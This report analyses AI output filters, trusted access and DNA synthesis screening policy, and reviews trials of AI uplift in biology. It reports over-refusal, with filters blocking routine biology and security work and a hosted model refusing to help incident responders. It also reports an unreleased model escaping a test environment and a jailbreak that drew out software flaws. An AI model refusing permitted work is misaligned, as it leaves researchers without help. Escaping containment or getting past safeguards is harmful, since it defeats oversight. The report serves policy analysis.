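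Repeated flags are weaker evidence of misuse than they would be if false alarms occurred at random, because false alarms are concentrated among people whose honest work resembles misuse. With random false alarms, someone who made 100 requests a month would have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of three or more flags in a month. If 5 per cent of a virologist's requests set off the filter, the chance at the same volume is almost nine in ten, so a rule that suspended accounts after three flags in a month would suspend most such virologists.

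The classifiers on Fable 5 went well beyond questions about weapons and blocked most biological research and many security tasks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that a weaker model had to take over in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. This is not directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent in Anthropic's research, because a session can contain many requests. Still, it suggests that disruption to users rises quickly when a developer extends a filter from weapons to the surrounding science.

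### Refusals in biology and computer security

A biology researcher complained on OpenAI's user forum that the company's models had unpredictably refused routine tasks for more than a year (*Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*). The researcher was considering cancelling the subscription, because an unreliable assistant is little help when an experiment has a deadline. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, and people who have no trouble rarely post about it.

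Anthropic's revisions are better evidence. In August the company announced, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), that it had cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Fable now gave users more help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that virology and toxicology remained off limits. Three months later, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests and 60 per cent fewer security requests than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

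If the two biology figures measure the same thing, Fable now blocks less than a tenth as many biology requests as it did at launch. Anthropic says the latest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. If every round of changes left protection intact, more than nine in ten of the original blocks made nobody safer. Outsiders can't check this, because no published measurements would reveal a drop in protection. Security blocks had already fallen by about 60 per cent between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but part of that fall came from a change of policy rather than better accuracy. Anthropic had begun letting Fable look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them.

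Chatbots have also given answers they should have withheld. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* summarizes a New York Times investigation in which researchers shared more than a dozen exchanges containing dangerous biological guidance. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act. She also said the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". A filter can evidently refuse teachers and doctors too often and still answer a few dangerous questions, so counting refusals is a poor way to judge it.

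A model's refusal can hinder security staff when they urgently need help responding to an attack. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to CyberExperts' summary of an article by security researchers at Talos, Hugging Face's main hosted model refused to help examine the evidence, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. This is a second-hand account of one incident, but the problem is likely to recur because investigating an attack involves handling the same code as carrying one out.

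### Trusted access

Developers' main remedy is trusted access for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards for biology and security. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. Life sciences approval relaxes only the safeguards that interfere with professional research, so the safeguards against hacking still apply to an approved biologist.

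Anthropic also lets business customers outside the security programme use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. These customers get much of the defensive benefit but cannot give the model arbitrary tasks.

OpenAI has similar schemes. In February 2026 it opened Trusted Access for Cyber to security professionals, with identity checks, and in April it released GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to approved organisations. Both companies check customers as DNA suppliers do, but an AI developer can also keep monitoring what the customer does after the sale.

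Vetting helps most with legitimate users, such as virologists, whose work often triggers the filters. Once they have their own version of the model, a flag on a public account is more likely to indicate misuse, and the developer can keep stricter filters on public accounts while blocking less legitimate work. But someone has to decide whom to trust. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations. A virologist at a small university abroad may have as good a reason to use it as one at an American drug company, but find it harder to prove.

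An approved organisation's account can also be misused. An insider or a thief with a stolen password would face weaker filters than a member of the public, and a front company might pass the approval checks, as Megaspeed passed for an ordinary Singaporean customer. Developers therefore need to monitor trusted accounts at least as closely as public ones, even though trusted customers have the most valuable secrets and object most strongly to monitoring.

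### Who checks the developer

Most of the evidence on classifiers comes from the company that built them. The American and British governments and several private organisations helped Anthropic test Fable 5 before its release, and they and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours on it in total. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers consider the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but it gave no figures from their tests. Developers decide how much access outside testers get, and can usually decide what to publish.

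Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 sets a minimum number of hours of adversarial testing that a safeguard must withstand, or a maximum share of honest users that it may refuse. According to Forrester, the American framework for showing models to the government before release, established by an executive order in June 2026, is voluntary.

The American government can act fast. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it barred all foreign nationals from using them. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique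 more than 99 per cent of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

Anthropic found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same flaws. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others can check it by running those models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, described Anthropic's filters as so aggressive that they became a joke among security workers on launch day, but its signatories were more worried about losing the model altogether.

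The episode suggests that a government can enforce a control on outputs within hours, but the government had no published standard for doing so. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* notes that officials did not disclose how much evidence they required or how a company could appeal. The existence of a jailbreak alone can't be the standard, because the British institute has found one in every system it has examined.

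Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a severity scale that could fill this gap. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would apparently have scored low on the first criterion. The criteria are sensible, but companies have a reason to understate the severity of their own failures, so the scale would be more useful if an outside body applied it.

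Even a perfect standard would apply only to models that a developer still runs. The government could switch off Fable because Anthropic hosted it, but people who have downloaded a model can remove its safeguards and ignore any later order. A filter on a hosted model therefore withholds only the help that the best open model cannot yet give. Attackers can also use GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face could use when its hosted model refused. The filter is most useful in the months before open models catch up. The British institute argues that strong safeguards can give society time to adapt, though they cannot prevent all misuse.

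## Audits and cost studies of DNA and laboratory equipment controls

An AI model can give biological advice but cannot supply the materials, which for most genetic engineering include synthetic DNA. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer's advice came from a filtered chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook. However, many suppliers screen orders badly or not at all, and few laws require them to do better.

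### How a supplier screens an order

Screening usually begins with software that compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Harmless organisms share some DNA with dangerous ones. The 2024 American rules therefore did not count a sequence as a concern if an unregulated organism also had it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025). Chan and colleagues recommend that suppliers also check the protein the DNA would produce.

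The supplier also checks the customer. An employee may look up the person's employer and publications, and check the name against sanctions lists. A virologist who orders part of a virus probably has a good reason, but the same order from someone with no connection to research is harder to explain.

If either check raises doubts, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer what the DNA is for, or ask the customer's institution to confirm the project. The supplier then fills or refuses the order and, if the doubts remain, reports it to the authorities. The supplier also keeps a record so that investigators could trace the DNA if somebody misused it later.

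DNA suppliers don't all screen for the same sequences, so an order that one company stops for review may pass at another. No government has published a detailed enough standard for which sequences are dangerous, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which Sentinel Bio staff wrote for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. An industry consortium has tried to fix this by sorting more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, but companies don't have to use its work.

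### Two decades of voluntary screening

Some companies began voluntarily screening DNA orders in the early 2000s. In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended mandatory standards and proposed that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers who met them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that officials preferred voluntary guidance because it was easier to update than a law and required no new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023.

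Gene synthesis companies disagreed about how much screening they could afford. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed comparing orders automatically with a fixed list of sequences, without human analysis. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the proposal within months after criticism. Later that year, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening protocol.

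The United States first tied research money to screening in a 2024 framework, about 18 years after the advisory board suggested it. Suppliers only had to attest that they screened, and the minimum length for screening was due to fall from 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) to 50 in October 2026. But in May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* recounts, and they took 18 months to do so.

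### The policy of November 2026

The replacement, NSTM-6, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

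Verification is the main improvement on the 2024 framework. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both screeners and suppliers. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier that wants to keep a customer cannot quietly ignore the warning.

Buyers also have a strong reason to comply. According to NTI, violators can lose their funding immediately and be cut off from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers, who will probably have to check what hundreds of laboratories buy.

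NIST may struggle to carry out its duties under the policy, which makes them subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers verified screening real progress, but he told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it (as relayed by 王). If NIST verifies too few screeners before the deadline, the government will have to postpone the rules or leave researchers with few places to buy DNA.

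Esvelt also objects that the policy does not require screening of orders shorter than 50 nucleotides and covers only researchers with federal funding. Lowering the length limit would cause more false alarms, because a short sequence is weaker evidence of its origin than a long one. But IFP reports that one existing tool can screen sequences of 30 nucleotides with few false positives, so the limit could probably be lowered.

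NSTM-6's restriction to federal funding is more serious. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, but that figure understates the gap, because a malicious buyer is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy directly regulates purchases by people whom universities and funding agencies already supervise, and it affects everyone else only if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. NTI notes that nothing requires suppliers to do so, and that companies with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

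### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. H.R. 10197 followed in August and went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines and requires the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year. Either bill will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

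Support for such a law is unusually broad. In an open letter of June 2026, AI executives and life scientists, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and the Nobel laureate David Baker, asked Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls screening a rare point of consensus between the heads of the major AI companies and their critics. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, signed because AI and biotechnology are advancing faster than the safeguards.

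Some signatories also have a commercial interest in the proposal. A rule on DNA suppliers costs AI companies nothing and might reduce pressure for stricter rules on their models. Large DNA suppliers that already screen would benefit if their cheaper competitors had to do the same. These interests make the consensus weaker evidence for the proposal than it appears from the list of names, though they don't make the proposal a bad one.

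| Place | Who must screen | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, NSTM-6 | Suppliers to federally funded buyers | Buyers can lose funding | In full force from October 2027 |
| United States, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Private suppliers too | Federal rules, details not settled | Before Congress |
| European Union, Biotech Act | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits, fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Proposed, adoption expected in 2027 |
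| United Kingdom | Nobody, under guidance from 2024 | None | Mandatory screening is a stated priority |
| New Zealand, Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers | Offences for non-compliance | Stalled over rules on genetically modified organisms |
| China | Nobody, under national rules | None | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

The European proposal is the most ambitious because it would apply regardless of who funds the buyer. It would also require benchtop synthesizers to include screening. But member states would carry out the audits, so a supplier might face a strict inspector in one country and a lenient one in another, as sellers of explosives precursors have.

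China matters most among the countries without a mandate. About 33 per cent of the world's roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA are there, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU, according to IFP. BGI, Tsingke and some other major Chinese companies belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) takes this as a sign that industry standards can succeed even when governments barely cooperate. But membership is voluntary, and distrust between China and the United States makes it harder for them to share information about suspicious customers.

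American rules can affect foreign suppliers through their customers. IFP's report describes a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers needed to qualify for American research grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of synthetic DNA purchases, and that American requirements could make about half of all orders worldwide less risky. This is a large effect for a national law, but a malicious buyer could still choose a supplier that the requirements don't affect.

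### Tests of suppliers and their software

Placing test orders is the best way to learn whether suppliers screen, and the results so far are poor. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a test in which nearly all the suppliers, including most of the IGSC members among them, shipped material that the testers thought they should have stopped. Experts disputed the methods of a widely discussed 2025 study of this kind. A filled test order does not necessarily show that the supplier missed a real danger, because companies may reasonably fill an order that poses little risk by itself.

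According to IFP, several unpublished studies also found that screening is inadequate across the industry. The researchers withheld the results to avoid revealing which suppliers were weak. That is a good reason, but outsiders have to trust a few people's account of the evidence. Sentinel Bio's staff, who campaign for mandatory screening, took part in one of the studies. Regular tests by NIST would be more convincing, especially if the agency published overall pass rates without naming companies.

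Public information also suggests that few suppliers screen. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The true number is probably higher, because a company can screen without advertising it. But in interviews across 15 African countries, researchers said the suppliers they used did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules.

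Researchers have tested the screening software separately. It looks for sequences that resemble known ones, so AI tools that design new proteins could make dangerous proteins harder to recognise. According to Chan and colleagues, Wittmann and colleagues demonstrated this weakness and told those responsible before publishing. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes the repair as a joint effort across several sectors. In results that *Science* published in 2025, the updated programs detected about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to keep their function.

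This result is encouraging because defenders found the problem first and fixed most of it. The remaining 3 per cent may be less dangerous than they appear, since a few harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way did not reliably work when researchers made them. But the design tools dated from about 2023, and later tests found that the updated programs still vary in quality. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that many current screening protocols may need further repairs because of what AI agents can now do.

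A detection rate of 97 per cent also applies only to screened orders. If half of all orders go through screening software, it catches about 49 per cent of dangerous ones at most. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would add less than two percentage points, while extending the software to every order would double the share caught. IFP therefore wants more people to work on coverage, even though AI evasion is the more interesting technical problem.

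### How many suppliers need to screen

IFP argues that screening by DNA suppliers can still be useful even if one supplier is careless, using a model that Sentinel Bio developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. The model is a Markov chain, in which a buyer moves between stages with set probabilities. Fear of detection may stop the buyer before they order. If not, they either identify a supplier that does not screen or choose one without knowing whether it screens. A supplier that catches the order may report the buyer, and a buyer who is neither arrested nor discouraged tries again.

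IFP finds that patchy screening achieves almost nothing, that the benefit grows quickly once 50 to 60 per cent of suppliers screen, and that 80 per cent is a sensible target. A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose suppliers who screen catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders and buyers choose suppliers at random. After each refusal, some buyers give up, the police find others, and the rest try again.

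| Suppliers that screen | Buyers who eventually succeed if half stop after each refusal | Buyers who eventually succeed if a tenth stop after each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% |

These numbers are only an illustration, but they support IFP's main point, since each extra supplier adds more benefit as coverage rises. They also show no special threshold at 80 per cent, as IFP acknowledges. In the middle column, going from 80 to 100 per cent cuts the success rate by more than half, so 80 per cent would be a poor place to stop. The results also depend heavily on what happens after a refusal. In the right-hand column, where suppliers turn people away without reporting them, even 80 per cent coverage achieves little.

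The target will also be hard to reach. If every supplier of gene-length DNA in the United States, China and the EU screened its orders, about 69 per cent of suppliers would be covered. Without China, the figure would be 36 per cent. Voluntary screening elsewhere could make up some of the difference. Large companies also handle more orders than small ones, so the share of orders screened could be higher than the share of companies that screen.

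Zakaria and colleagues are more optimistic about gradual progress. They want suppliers in poorer countries to start with basic checks and improve over time, because requiring the most advanced methods immediately might discourage them from taking part. This need not conflict with the model, because a few suppliers with basic screening would add little protection at first but might be the only way to reach high coverage later.

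### The LoJack analogy and public lists

The model assumes that buyers do not know which suppliers screen. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced the device, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars carried it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. If DNA suppliers are equally hard to tell apart, screening by some also helps prevent misuse of the others.

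However, a thief who steals 50 cars has about a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one with a transmitter if 2 per cent of cars have them. A person planning one biological attack may place only a few orders, and so is much less likely to choose a supplier with controls. LoJack is therefore good evidence that hidden protection can deter professional criminals, but weaker evidence that low coverage would deter a single attacker. IFP seems to accept this, since its own target is 80 per cent coverage.

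A larger problem is that suppliers often reveal that they screen. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron announces its compliance and its IGSC membership in *Sequence screening*. Under the 2024 framework, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* linked to a public list of suppliers that attested to screening. Under NSTM-6, HHS will maintain an official public list of Adherent Suppliers, according to the CITI Program's guide for research organisations, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

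Such a list only partly undermines the model's assumption. Suppose that 160 of 200 suppliers screen and 120 of them are on the list. Half of the 80 unlisted suppliers still screen, so avoiding the list lowers a buyer's chance of choosing a supplier that screens from 80 to 50 per cent. In the middle column of the table, the success rate would rise from 44 to 71 per cent. IFP warns against public lists for this reason, though Sentinel Bio welcomed NSTM-6 as a major step.

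The government can hardly avoid telling grant recipients which suppliers they may use. It could share the list only with registered institutions, but thousands of people would need access, so it would probably not stay secret. A better solution is to legally require every American supplier to screen. Selling without screening would then be illegal, and a supplier's absence from the list would no longer suggest that it sells without screening.

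### What screening costs

Checking DNA sequences is now cheap. Free programs can compare thousands of nucleotides per second, and IFP argues that no supplier can credibly call this step too expensive. Checking customers costs more because it takes staff time. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. When the AI gathered information on its own, the cost fell to about $0.20.

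A typical order of gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210. If the supplier repeated the check for every order, the human version would add 7 to 20 per cent to the price and the AI-assisted version 0.6 to 1.7 per cent. A regular customer needs a full check much less often, so even human review might add only a dollar or two per order. A shared credential would reduce the cost further, because a researcher who buys from three companies currently has to pass three separate checks.

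These figures make the commercial objection to screening fairly weak, but they leave out some of the burden on honest customers. A false alarm can delay an experiment by days, which may cost a laboratory far more than $14. AI reviewers might also wrongly flag researchers at little-known institutions more often, because these researchers have fewer publications and less information online. An average accuracy figure could hide this problem, so NIST should test for it separately.

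The best-known estimate of the benefits is a cost-benefit analysis for the United Kingdom, published in December 2025 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to IFP, the analysis found that every £1 spent on mandatory screening would save society £3.50, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), a minister told Parliament that the British government's science department had invited the centre to present the study.

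If both figures describe the same yearly flows, they imply costs of about £60 million and benefits of £210 million a year. Almost all the benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so the result depends on how much screening reduces their probability. If a pandemic would cost the country £500 billion, screening would have to prevent one about every 2,400 years to produce a benefit of £210 million a year. It would pay for itself if it prevented one every 8,300 years. Nobody can measure such small probabilities, and IFP knows of no case in which someone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

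The estimate is therefore more useful for showing how little screening has to achieve to be worthwhile than for predicting what it will achieve. Even if the centre overestimated the benefits threefold, screening would still be justified, though only just. A purely national analysis also leaves out the benefits to other countries of preventing a pandemic in Britain.

Zakaria and colleagues say that the economic case in both the UK and the EU can remain favourable after accounting for suppliers' and researchers' concerns. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares several policies without recommending one. Its funding included a gift from Sentinel Bio, which also employs the people who wrote IFP's report. A good deal of the evidence in this field comes from connected organisations, though this does not make RAND Europe's analysis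 wrong. The field is small, with fewer than 50 people in the world working full-time on DNA synthesis security by IFP's count.

Mandatory screening, like the rules on explosives precursors, could be hardest on small suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve established companies. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would instead prevent capture and support innovation. The outcome probably depends on what compliance involves, since free software and outside screening services would help small companies, while a requirement to employ specialist reviewers would favour large ones.

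### Benchtop synthesizers

When a laboratory makes DNA on its own benchtop synthesizer, no company sees the order unless the machine sends it to one. Few laboratories have these machines so far, but IFP expects them to spread and to make longer sequences. An outside screener can refuse a job only if the machine must get approval before running it. The choice between requiring approval and leaving the machine unrestricted resembles the choice between hosted and open-weight AI models.

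The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 goes further and requires a machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It permits limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. Offline screening matters to companies that want to keep their designs secret, and IFP reports that modern cryptography makes it possible.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back the many older machines already in use or accept them as trade-ins. Acting early would leave fewer machines to replace. If laboratories own 1,000 unrestricted machines and buy 500 more each year, a three-year delay raises the number to replace from 1,000 to 2,500. Yet nobody appears to work full-time on securing these machines, according to both IFP and Monrad and colleagues.

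### Other equipment, services and living material

Before deciding to focus on DNA, Sentinel Bio and its research partners spent several months assessing more than 200 other points where governments or suppliers could intervene. These ranged from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, which are ventilated enclosures for handling infectious material. None looked as promising as DNA. Some inputs matter only for a narrow range of threats, so restricting them would push an attacker towards a different threat. Others are so simple that people can make their own.

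Buying a common tool also reveals very little about the buyer. If a million people buy pipettes and one of them is planning an attack, a customer check that wrongly suspects 1 per cent of buyers flags about 10,000 harmless ones. DNA suppliers see the sequence as well as the customer's name. Very few honest customers order dangerous sequences, so checking the sequence clears most of them before anyone investigates.

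Export controls already cover some larger instruments. The Australia Group's common list includes certain fermenters, freeze-dryers and advanced DNA synthesizers. These controls make it harder for a state to equip a weapons programme, but they do not apply when a laboratory buys from a supplier in its own country. Mehta and Hopkins add that export rules focus on listed products rather than the risks of DNA synthesis, so suppliers may have to follow two poorly aligned systems.

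Services may be a better target for controls than tools. Contract research organisations carry out experiments for customers, and cloud laboratories let customers run automated equipment remotely. Both could reduce the practical skill an attacker needs, but both also know who their customers are and what work they want done. NSTM-6 regulates purchases of DNA and synthesizers, not these services in general. In November 2026, Sentinel Bio announced a programme that will begin with contract and automated laboratories, along with physical materials such as live pathogens.

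Live pathogens are the main challenge to the idea that DNA is the decisive chokepoint. IFP ranks them as comparably important because someone who has a live pathogen does not need to build it from synthetic DNA. Gronvall similarly objects that screening leaves other routes open. Monrad and colleagues report that new laboratory techniques mean screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. They remain committed to screening but say they would give it a lower priority if technology made it much less reliable.

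Gronvall would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences, which also help against natural outbreaks. IFP agrees that these are the long-term answer but expects them to take years, since even the record-breaking Covid-19 vaccine rollout left poor countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. At the British study's implied cost of about £60 million a year for screening, a rich country can afford both screening and these defences.

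## Randomised trials of AI help with laboratory work

Someone who gets past a DNA supplier's checks still has to do the laboratory work. Novices might fail at it because they don't know what to do, or because they lack tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people usually gain through practice. An AI model can explain a procedure but can't supply manual skill. If most novices fail for lack of knowledge, AI advice could leave output filters and supplier checks as the main obstacles for some of them. If the problem is lack of skill, most will fail even with AI advice, and a gap in the controls on outputs or materials will do less damage.

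Uplift trials test this directly. Researchers give some people AI and others only the internet, usually at random, and compare how well they do.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers to block the answers. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or were much shorter.

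Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or having more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect, but weak evidence that AI made no difference.

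Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell culture task (keeping cells alive and growing), 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and they finished about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

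Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense if novices mainly needed to see somebody do the work. But more than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher, even though it depends heavily on tacit knowledge. The difficulty of hands-on work seems to vary a lot between tasks, and experts didn't predict very well which tasks would be hardest.

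### Wrong advice

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choosing the right materials and method, which people could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle.

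However, many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from this group, about 41 per cent of people with a workable plan succeeded, compared with 21 per cent of all 56. The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

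People who spotted the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work, so correct advice might not have helped the others as much. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, which is that participants were held back by a lack of manual skill that a better model will not fix. If bad advice held them back, a better model might fix that.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a security strategy. They and their co-authors draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is more useful for judging which skills a task needs than for judging how quickly a beginner can learn them. The planners of the Active Site trial also consulted experts, and still expected far more novices to succeed than did.

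### Tasks on a computer

AI helps novices much more when the work is entirely digital. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold.

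Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. This result is less impressive than it sounds because ten people answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each multiple-choice question. On one of the longer tasks, AI made no clear difference, perhaps because the researchers had already given everyone the key scientific paper. Much of AI's help may come from finding the right information.

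The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect when non-experts wrote laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those without it, with a range of 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports this as almost five times more likely, a common misreading that treats odds as probabilities. If 20 per cent of people succeeded without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 per cent succeeded with it, or 2.7 times as many.

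The institute checked some of the protocols in a laboratory, which tests whether the instructions work but not whether the people who wrote them could follow them. Transformer also quotes the institute's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Without a published comparison group, we can't tell how many would have succeeded without AI.

### Developers' own trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's trial of an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and a repeat test no longer found uplift above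 the threshold. A much smaller planning study by RAND (2024) found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI, but it tested models from the summer of 2023.

Amazon counted AI as providing uplift only if it improved both plans written from scratch and plans that people had already drafted. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale. A model that helped beginners a lot but did little for an existing plan would not count. The finding of no material uplift in biology therefore does not rule out some help from AI.

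Anthropic tested more qualified people for its system card, the report it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one trial, biologists wrote a protocol for a difficult virus. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a digest of the system card, they averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview appears to be better, but Opus 4.6 probably wasn't worse at biology than Opus 4.5, so some of these differences may be chance.

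Anthropic measures uplift against the tools that people had in 2023. This baseline is sensible for estimating how much AI has added to the danger overall, but poor for estimating how much safer the world would be if Anthropic withheld its newest model, because an attacker could use a recent open-weight model instead.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | AI models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
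| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Internet only | Mid-2025 | Core tasks completed by 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices on computers | Internet only | Mid-2025 | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts writing protocols | Internet only | 2025 or earlier | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
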